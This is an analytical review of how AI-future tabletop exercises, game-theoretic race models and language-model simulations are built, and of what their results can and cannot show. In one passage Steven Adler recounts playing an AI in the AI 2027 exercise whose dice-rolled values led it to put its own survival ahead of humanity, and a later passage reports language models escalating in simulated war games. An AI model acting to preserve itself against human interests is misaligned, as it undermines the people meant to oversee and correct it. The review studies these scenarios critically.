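The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs its own tabletop exercise. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival's announcement of a session in Munich, quotes the group's description. Play starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it was the last point in the scenario that felt to them anything like a robust prediction. Most games end with the development of superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

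*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, China, a leading AI company, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months.

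In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. Its abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, however the players prepared for it, and a dice roll at the start determined its values. The roll went badly, so Adler's character had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. When a game like this ends in superintelligence, that outcome comes mostly from the forecast. The players decide how governments and companies respond along the way, and the referee judges even those responses. One participant complained in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that the game master had time only for quick, ad hoc decisions about players' more creative strategies.

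The exercise and the scenario also influence each other. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that about 25 tabletop exercises informed their scenario, *AI 2027*, in which they aimed to predict accurately. The scenario then became the starting point for the exercise. The Munich organiser asked players to spend at least ten minutes on the scenario's website beforehand, so they could have absorbed the designers' assumptions from the reading as well as from the rules.

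Such a loop can be useful because players may find a move the writers overlooked, which the next draft can take into account. But a scenario and an exercise that share premises will tend to agree, so their agreement shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. The loop is also spreading. Contrary Research has a game set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, with an AI as game master, and its introduction says that "this is the trajectory the world is on". CFG, a European think tank, gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while writing its own scenarios.

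### Exercises for officials

RAND's exercises have lighter rules, so their results depend more on the script and the players. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has already built it and asks the government for help. Across six runs, players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

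The report acknowledges that the recommendations followed from the players' prior judgements. This makes its finding more useful, because it identifies the beliefs on which the policy disagreement depends. The exercise can't show which of those beliefs is correct, but researchers could investigate them by other means.

The four runs of RAND's robot scenario allow a rough comparison between player groups. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all the players in the fourth were current or former government officials. In all four runs the players wanted to know who was behind the cyberattack. Since such different groups agreed, the question most likely came from the script, which left out that information in the first turn. The players supplied the reason it mattered. They thought the United States would need to prepare militarily against China if China was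 responsible, but cooperate rapidly with China if a rogue AI was, and that it could not do both. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible for a workshop but makes any differences between the groups harder to interpret.

The format of the RAND reports also influences the findings, since each one lists the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and more intelligence work, among other things. Players might equally have concluded that the government should do less, but a report organised this way has no obvious place for that conclusion.

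Other organisers brief their players first. At a symposium in Washington in April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) used the institute's own research to brief players before the crisis began. The European exercises of 2026, which RAND ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, put fifteen to twenty senior officials in each session. Officials at that level know how cabinets behave, and organisers have the best chance of learning something from them on that subject. The officials are less likely to know much about AI beyond what they learned in the briefing.

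### Teaching, exploring and recommending

Designers often reply that prediction isn't the purpose. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, says the game lets decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as mainly a teaching tool that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. Rich Girven of RAND, reporting on 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* says players have found the exercise useful for building their own models of how AI will go. The team hopes millions of people will eventually play an online version.

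This is a fair defence of using games to teach players and explore possibilities. A player who loses because a rival stole their research will probably take computer security more seriously, and that lesson doesn't depend on how often such thefts occur. Exploration doesn't need probabilities either, since a single game can reveal a possibility nobody had considered. But the defence doesn't cover every use of these games. The Intelligence Rising study ends with advice to governments, and *AI 2027* used its exercises to inform a forecast. Even preparing for crises requires some view of which ones are likely, because a ministry that prepares for one has less time for the others.

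Games used for teaching can also mislead. The referees of Intelligence Rising set the pace of AI progress partly to change players' beliefs, and they saw those beliefs change a lot. The pace turned out to be about right, but players would have found the game just as convincing if it had been wrong.

### Designs that would separate the sources

Designers could test how much the victory conditions contributed to the refusal to delay by changing them and keeping everything else the same. Some groups would play the existing rules, some would play without victory conditions, and some would play a game that might end after any turn, so that nobody knew which turn was the last. This would take a manageable number of games. If no team delayed in about 40 games, the true rate of delay under the present rules is probably below 7%. At that rate, four or more delays in 20 games would happen by chance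 only about one time in twenty. Twenty games of the usual length would take around 90 hours.

Some games already played could provide a comparison. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research into how governments might regulate advanced AI, and they excluded the games that used it from their study. If government teams were less reactive in those games, a lack of ready-made options would explain part of the earlier finding. The comparison would be imperfect because players in 2023 also knew more about AI than players in 2020.

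Researchers could test the referee's influence by having several people who had no part in the design rule separately on the same written record of actions, with the same dice rolls, as Epstein's models did. These referees should write down their reasons, so that readers can see rules such as the extra check on American nationalisation. But a fixed record can't show how the players would have reacted to a different ruling. Testing that requires new games under different referees.

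To test what produces the blocs, designers could replace the real names with Country A, Country B and two unnamed companies, keep the same numbers, and see whether each company still sides with its own government. If it does, the structure of the game is enough to produce blocs, but if the blocs disappear, they came from what players believe about China and the United States. Asking players before the game what they expect would be even easier, and would show whether the game produced anything they hadn't predicted.

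Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for games run by other teams, in other parts of the world and with other kinds of players. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* has since used language models to play the companies and compared the results with Intelligence Rising's recurring patterns. Games with Chinese officials in the Chinese roles would be harder to arrange, but they would be the most direct test of a portrayal that has so far come mostly from Americans and Europeans.

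## Game-theoretic and agent-based models of AI races

In a strategy game, it is hard to tell whether a team raced because of the rules or because of who was playing. A mathematical race model has no players, only the modeller's description of what each developer wants and how it chooses. Anyone can follow the steps from there to the result, so readers can see fairly precisely which results the modeller assumed and which had to be derived.

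### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

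Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters. When μ is small, ability barely separates the teams, so a team can overtake the rest by being slightly less careful.

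Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would gain by changing alone. Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also causes a disaster slightly more often in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

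se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If this exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, the same weighing of gain against loss gives s = x/(1 + e). With μ = e = 1, s = x/2, so the most capable possible team is as careful as a team that doesn't know its own capability, and every other team is less careful. The winner's capability averages 2/3, its safety averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

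In the final case, every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other team must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which would earn it roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it earns s(1 − e). The most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is the level that makes these payoffs equal, s = Δ/e. Suppose again that μ = e = 1. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. With 0.8 and 0.2, its safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. A leader that knew only its own capability would have run a 60% risk in both cases.

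The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

### Which results restate the set-up

A team's score is its ability minus its level of safety (c − s), so skimping on safety helps a team win by definition. The result that teams who want to win will skimp therefore follows directly from the scoring rule. The result that danger falls when ability counts for more follows almost as directly.

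Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not always. With μ = 5, e = 0.5 and private information, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances in that case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues call their information result surprising. Part of this result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and this holds throughout the model. But few developers are ignorant of their own ability. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy may prevent the trust an agreement needs.

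The other claim, that teams are more dangerous when they also know their rivals' capabilities, already fails in the last row of the table. It also depends on the rule for who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave luck a part in the race. With k standing for capability minus safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

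where m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and practically always when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the rule becomes the one in *Racing to the precipice*. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high.

Under the original rule, two equally capable states that know they are equal take no precautions at all, because Δ is zero. Under the new rule, with full enmity, their equilibrium safety level is s = 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. Even at m = 10, it is 0.2. So the alarming part of the information result holds only if the slightest lead can settle the race. Somebody deciding whether AI companies should disclose their progress to each other would want to know how much a small lead is worth, and that question might not have come up without the models.

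### Developers who imitate

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers tend to copy whoever earns more instead of calculating their best strategy. They race in pairs, and the main runs have 100 of them. Each developer either always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or starts safe and then repeats its rival's previous move.

Finishing the race takes W rounds of safe development. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and moves at a speed v greater than 1. Each round, the two developers share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a prize B. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. Monitors may also catch it in any round, and it then forfeits that round's benefit.

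The imitation rule is a formula. A developer earning f copies another earning g with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f)))

where β is the strength of selection. At β = 0.1, it copies somebody who earns 10 more about 73% of the time.

When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. The average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are then:

| Strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
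|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)v | (1 − p)v/2 |

The speed v multiplies the payoffs because an unsafe developer finishes in W/v rounds. Both boundaries in the study come from this table. Developers do better all safe than all unsafe if 1/2 exceeds (1 − p)v/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/v

Imitation, however, favours the strategy with the larger row total. Safety spreads only if 1/2 exceeds 3(1 − p)v/2, or

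p > 1 − 1/(3v)

For v = 1.5, the boundaries are p = 33% and p = 78%. Above 78%, developers become safe without regulation. Below 33%, they become unsafe and earn more that way, so a rule enforcing safety lowers their payoffs. Regulation helps between the two boundaries, where developers become unsafe even though they would earn more if all were safe. At p = 60%, for instance, developers earn 0.5 each if all are safe and 0.3 each if all are unsafe. Unsafe conduct still spreads, because an unsafe developer's payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe rival add up to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a safe developer. The conditional strategy doesn't move these boundaries, since one slow round is enough to lose the prize. With five developers in each race, the upper boundary rises to 94%.

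Part of the middle region depends on imitation rather than on the payoffs. Between 67% and 78%, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns less than 1/2. So if everyone were already safe, developers who calculated their payoffs would have no reason to change, and regulation would be unnecessary.

The region where regulation does harm depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and their model leaves out people outside the race. They also tried disasters that hurt the rival developer, but this didn't move the short-race boundaries. Suppose each setback also harmed outsiders by h times what a safe developer earns. The lower boundary would become (v − 1)/(v + h). With h = 10, it would fall from 33% to about 4%, and most of the region would disappear.

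In a long race the prize is too distant to matter, and the risk thresholds depend on the revenue b and the cost of safety c. Without monitoring, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when the risk p exceeds 2c/b, while imitation favours conditional safety over constant unsafety when p exceeds c/b. Han and colleagues set c = 1 and b = 4, which puts these thresholds at 50% and 25%. Between them, developers tend to choose safety even though they would earn more if all were unsafe, so Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should be encouraged in that range. But these settings assume that a safe developer spends half its revenue on safety. If c were 0.2, the thresholds would be 10% and 5%.

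The study fits none of these numbers to data. Its justification is that data on the race are hard to get and that nobody can foresee a technology's effects until it is well developed, which is too late for a model to guide policy. That is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't make the settings realistic. Like Schelling's model of segregation, this one works as a counterexample. It refutes the idea that enforcing safety always helps developers as a group, but it doesn't show which region any actual industry is in. The conclusion calls the model "directly useful for policy makers", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

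### People in the developers' place

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race of this kind online, with the two players in each pair acting as rival companies. The payoffs in each round came from the 2019 model with b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5 and no monitoring. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player who had advanced further won 100 points. A winner who had been unsafe throughout then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had been unsafe half the time ran half that risk.

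The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. Those levels lie on either side of the 78% boundary, but the comparison is loose because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and players could not imitate one another over generations. The experiment found no significant difference between the groups. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

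The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among participants who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048), but the association was no longer significant without first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these as exploratory associations, not causes. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

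The researchers then built a new evolutionary model, adding a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. Under strong selection (β = 2), conditional safety dominates at 90% risk and the new strategy at 60%. The model matched the participants best at β = 0.01, where a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time. So it fits best when payoffs have little influence on behaviour. The model reproduces the pattern across the risk levels, but the researchers chose its strategies and noise level after seeing the same data, so a new group of players would be a better test.

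Even so, the experiment is more informative about behaviour than another run of the model would have been, because the players could act in ways the designers didn't expect, and their behaviour did contradict the registered predictions. It is limited evidence about real companies, since the participants were members of the public playing for points over about nine rounds, and 44% of them were from South Africa.

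### Different structures, opposite answers

Whether competition makes AI more dangerous in these models depends on their other assumptions. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses buy access to an AI model and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. They will pay more for a safer one, so competition among these businesses generally raises the provider's spending on safety. *Racing to the precipice* has no such customers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that existing models mostly assume winner-takes-all races and leave out the social setting, such as users' expectations.

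In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and the danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so identical firms facing identical risks could do either. When the danger is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give way. More information would seem to help here because it is about what rivals are doing, whereas in *Racing to the precipice* it was about their capabilities.

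Being behind doesn't always encourage recklessness. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. In the online experiment, by contrast, players who had fallen behind had a reason to cut corners, because that was how they could catch up.

The same policy can help or hurt within a single model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner in expectation. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous on arrival depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size, so limits on computing power could reduce or increase that danger.

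RAND describes one of its models of the AGI race as "mathematically neutral", a way for policymakers to compare strategies whatever side they take. The algebra may well be neutral about the values people enter for the benefits of being first and the risks of acceleration, but treating the race as a trade-off between the two is a structural assumption. The examples above suggest that such assumptions can determine the answer, so robustness analysis is the natural response.

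### What the modellers fitted to data

The recent models of AI governance use little data. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* proposes matching the simulated firms in its policy laboratory to empirical distributions, but this has not yet been done. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* suggests that transparency laws could matter more than they seem to, because they shorten the delay between an incident and the government's response. The model has not yet been tested with a sensitivity analysis, which would measure how much its output changes when an input changes, so nobody knows whether this conclusion depends on the default input values.

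Sytsma (2026) is unusually open about the sources of the numbers in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a lagging economic bloc in AI quality, deployment, hardware and capital. Sytsma took capital's share of income (0.3) and its depreciation rate (7 to 12% a year) from standard economic statistics, and used the history of smartphones as a guide to how quickly a lead in deployment fades. Sytsma found no precedent for the strength of the feedback between AI quality and deployment, and so allowed any value from 0 to 1. The program then drew thousands of combinations of these values at random, with every value in a range equally likely.

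The two blocs converged in only 20 to 24% of runs. In 39 to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges, especially the range for the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so five eighths of it is positive, and a positive rate is enough to make the gap grow when hardware is plentiful. The rate was positive in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap.

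The upper limit of 0.50 partly reflects Sytsma's simplifying assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress stays out of the follower's reach. If that share were a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the draws would be positive. Sytsma describes lasting dominance as a "robust structural possibility" and says the results aren't precise forecasts. "Possibility" seems right, but the shares of runs don't measure how likely lasting dominance is.

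Defenders of race models say that they show what could happen and which quantity matters, and Sytsma's algebra does this better than the random draws. Suppose that a lead in AI quality fades by itself at a rate of 0.2 a year and a lead in deployment does too. With plentiful hardware, the gap still grows if

(effect of deployment on quality) × (effect of quality on deployment) > 0.2 × 0.2

Two effects of just over 0.2 are enough for a leader to pull away permanently, so this could happen without AI that improves itself. This result was not obvious beforehand, and it holds whichever range one prefers. One quantity to measure is therefore how much a company's AI improves because more people use it, and Sytsma advises governments to monitor this effect.

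## Simulations in which language models play the people

In the race models of the previous section, a formula determines how each developer chooses, and a reader who doubts the formula can replace it. Many newer simulations leave the choice to a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text. The designer writes a prompt that describes a role, a situation and often a list of possible actions. The language model replies with an action, and the rest of the simulation computes the consequences. A central design question for *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how AI systems get tested, is how much behaviour to leave to the language model and how much to write as rules.

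No theory specifies how a cabinet reacts to a rival's breakthrough in AI, so the designer of an ordinary agent-based model has to invent a rule. A language model is trained on histories and news reports that the designer never read, so it could supply outside information, much as an experienced player does in a strategy game.

But the simulation still contains assumptions about behaviour. Some come from the training text, which covers what people wrote about crises better than what they did in them. Others come from the later training that makes a model helpful and polite, and from the wording of the prompt. As Larooij and Törnberg point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), each answer results from billions of parameters, which makes it virtually impossible to find out why the model gave it. A sceptic can't adjust a model's portrayal of a Chinese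 minister by changing one number, as they could adjust the strength of selection in the race models' imitation formula.

### Why believable behaviour is weak evidence

The boom in these simulations followed *Generative Agents* (2023), which filled a small virtual town with characters run by a language model. The researchers wanted the characters to behave believably. They interviewed the characters, and 100 people compared the answers from four versions of the software with answers written by a person.

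Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers in which several language-model agents interact and stand for people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation. Researchers, hired online workers or another language model judged the results, or the researchers argued that the results resembled a familiar social pattern. Subjective validation was the only main technique in 22 papers. None included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary, and most relied on a single run.

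Believability is weak evidence that simulated people behave like real ones, because language models are trained to produce plausible text. Their output will usually sound right whether or not real people would have acted that way. Untrained judges are also bad at recognising machine-written text, and researchers can make the test easier to pass by not showing judges real and artificial examples side by side.

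Even an accurate judgement of a simulation may be about the wrong feature. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of social media simulations built to test how algorithms affect users. Researchers often validate these by checking whether the posts read like real ones, although the result depends on when and how users react to each other. Similarly, if a minister in a simulated AI race gives a convincing speech and signs a treaty, the speech is no evidence that a real minister would have signed it.

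Numerical comparisons are better, but they can also mislead. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of agents reproduced the collective cooperation of human groups, although the individual agents did not behave like individual people. This is another case of equifinality, since different behaviour produced the same total. If a designer changed the rules, the two kinds of group might well react differently.

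### Players that have read the theory

A language model may have been trained on the theory under test, on earlier experiments and on commentary about both. Its responses could therefore reflect what the simulation is supposed to show, which was not possible with the coins on Schelling's board.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) discuss a study in which language models played the naming game. Two agents meet at random and each picks a word. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. After many rounds the whole population settled on one word, and the researchers reported that a social convention had emerged spontaneously.

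Barrie and Törnberg object that part of the convergence came from a rule in the code, which, after a match, cut each agent's list of words down to the one that had just succeeded. They also object that the agents might have been repeating textbook results. When they showed the game's description to 14 language models and asked what it resembled, most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many predicted how the population would end up.

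*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, argues that contamination alone cannot explain the dynamics they observed. They may be right, since a model that can name a game does not necessarily play it as the textbook predicts. But a run that does end that way can't show which explanation is correct.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) measures how common the problem is across 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent language models, given only the instructions from each simulation, correctly guessed its purpose in 65% of cases. They did so in about 84% of strategic games and social dilemmas, the group closest to AI races. Older models had guessed correctly in 51% of cases, but they were tested on a pilot set of 39 papers, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models.

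The auditors also found that about half the prompts contained instructions that fixed the outcome in advance. In one study of how beliefs converge when fake news spreads, the researchers told the agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". This makes the study circular in the strict sense, but a reader who sees only the agents' conversations would struggle to notice. When the auditors repeated five well-known experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

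The results of a war game can also reflect assumptions built into it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They chose from 30 options adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, and Payne reports that the results support Kahn's framework. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers, so they had to work out for themselves which were more extreme. But Kahn's ideas had shaped the options and were very probably in the models' training text too, so the results add little support to what Kahn had already argued.

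Using historical scenarios does not avoid this problem. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) mention a set of Napoleonic war games in which the language model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A backcast, which runs a simulation over past dates to see whether it reproduces events, is a poor test of a language model that may have been trained on accounts of those events.

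### Language models and people in the same situations

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the early benchmark for war games. In its game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played advisers to the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated such teams, with one model writing each team's whole discussion. Of the 21 available actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 at rates that weren't statistically significantly different from the experts', GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. This is a lenient standard, because with only 48 human teams, real differences could go undetected.

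The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss their options. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the actions chosen. A designer who used these models to compare hawkish and cautious cabinets would have concluded that personalities don't matter, whether or not that is true of real cabinets.

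Newer models still often choose differently from people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six of them the same briefings and menus of actions that graduate students had used in four crisis simulations. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of cases in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students 17 to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. But only one group of students seems to have played each role, so we don't know how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

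*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models on the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to members of the public. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). The choice of model is therefore a structural assumption, and in this game it affected the results more than most parameters a designer might worry about.

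GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average with 54%, but over half of its games fitted none of the eleven common patterns of play. The people's games included all eleven patterns, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of only two. Some of this difference in range may come from the experiment's design, because each model played against itself and the people played against strangers.

Role descriptions now have a large effect. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race of three to five companies, it chose the unsafe option in 6% of its turns if the prompt described a cautious executive and in 63% if it described a risk-taker. This is an improvement on models that acted like sociopaths when told to play pacifists, but it also lets designers determine the result through the role descriptions.

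The researchers also checked whether a player could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A test of its knowledge of the rules alone would have made it look like a competent player.

### What a two-hour interview adds

The models might imitate people better if they were given more information about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours. The participants also answered survey questions, played five economic games for real money and repeated these tasks two weeks later. A language model then predicted each person's answers. The results below come from the November 2026 version,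 which used Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Agent given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

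An earlier version of this research became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. By the same measure, the interview agents in the table score 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

The interviews clearly helped the agents predict people's opinions, but not their choices in the games. There, the agents' predictions were no more accurate than guessing the average choice, and the agents tended to maximise their earnings more than people do. A simulation of an AI race most needs to get right the decisions people make against other players when something is at stake, so the survey results are a poor guide to how well such a simulation would work.

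### Thousands of runs

The best argument for using language models as players is that they are cheap. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that a typical analytical war game costs the US government hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Researchers usually play such a game once, from one starting scenario. With language models, they could write many scenarios, change one rule at a time and play each version thousands of times. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that such simulations could be worthwhile even if the models make substantial errors, as long as researchers keep verifying the results.

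More runs reduce only one kind of error. Suppose that 30% of real cabinets would escalate a certain crisis, and that a language model in their place escalates half the time. After 100 runs the estimate is about 50%, with a margin of ten points either way. After 10,000 runs the margin is one point, but the estimate is still 20 points too high. In general, if b is the bias that every run shares, σ the random spread of a single run and n the number of runs, then

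expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

and repetition shrinks only the second term.

A designer who varies one rule could reply that only the difference between the two versions matters. If the model escalates 20 points too often under both rules, the bias cancels out. Writing h₁ and h₂ for the human rates under the two rules, and b₁ and b₂ for the model's biases, the simulated difference is

(h₂ − h₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

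This is right only if the bias is the same under both rules, and there is evidence that it often isn't. Park and colleagues also ran their agents through five published experiments, each comparing two conditions. Agents given demographic facts exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the best-informed agents by 4.9. In one experiment that had almost no effect on people, the demographic agents showed a significant effect, and agents given only the survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. With thousands of runs, even a tiny artefact like this becomes statistically significant.

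The agents did better at ranking effects by size. Across the five experiments, the sizes of the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, so a designer may be able to use a simulation to find which of several changes matters most. Five experiments are few, though, and *Bias Cascade* (2026) had less encouraging results when it tested language models on 30 tasks based on classic social science experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when asked which way an effect would go but only 0.453 when it had to reproduce the effect by simulating the participants, so for these effects, asking the model directly would have been better than running the simulation.

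Using several models helps somewhat, because their biases differ. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the variance of the error to 55% of a single model's, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Some correlation is likely, since companies train their models on much of the same text. When models disagree as widely as they did in the race game, at least some of them must be wrong about people, but models that agree may share the same error.

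Repeated runs are much better at showing what causes a result inside the simulation. League and Dawson ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers with language models as the players. The players avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have found the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying whether the players get a goal and whether they choose their actions from a menu. The same method could show in an afternoon whether victory conditions stop language models from delaying deployment in a game like Intelligence Rising. Designers would still need human players to find out whether people react the same way, but they would know which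 rule to test first.

### When the simulated actors are AI systems

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that war games between language models provide data on language models, not on people. But some characters in a simulation of AI futures are AI systems, such as the one Adler played in the *AI 2027* exercise. In these roles, a language model is an example of what is being studied rather than a substitute for it. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI systems to make more strategic decisions, and want war games to be used to study both.

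Contamination is less of a problem here. Panda and Reddie suspect that language models escalate because the literature on nuclear strategy contains much about threats and resolve and little about accepting defeat. If so, an AI adviser in a real ministry would probably have the same tendency, and a game that revealed it would be informative.

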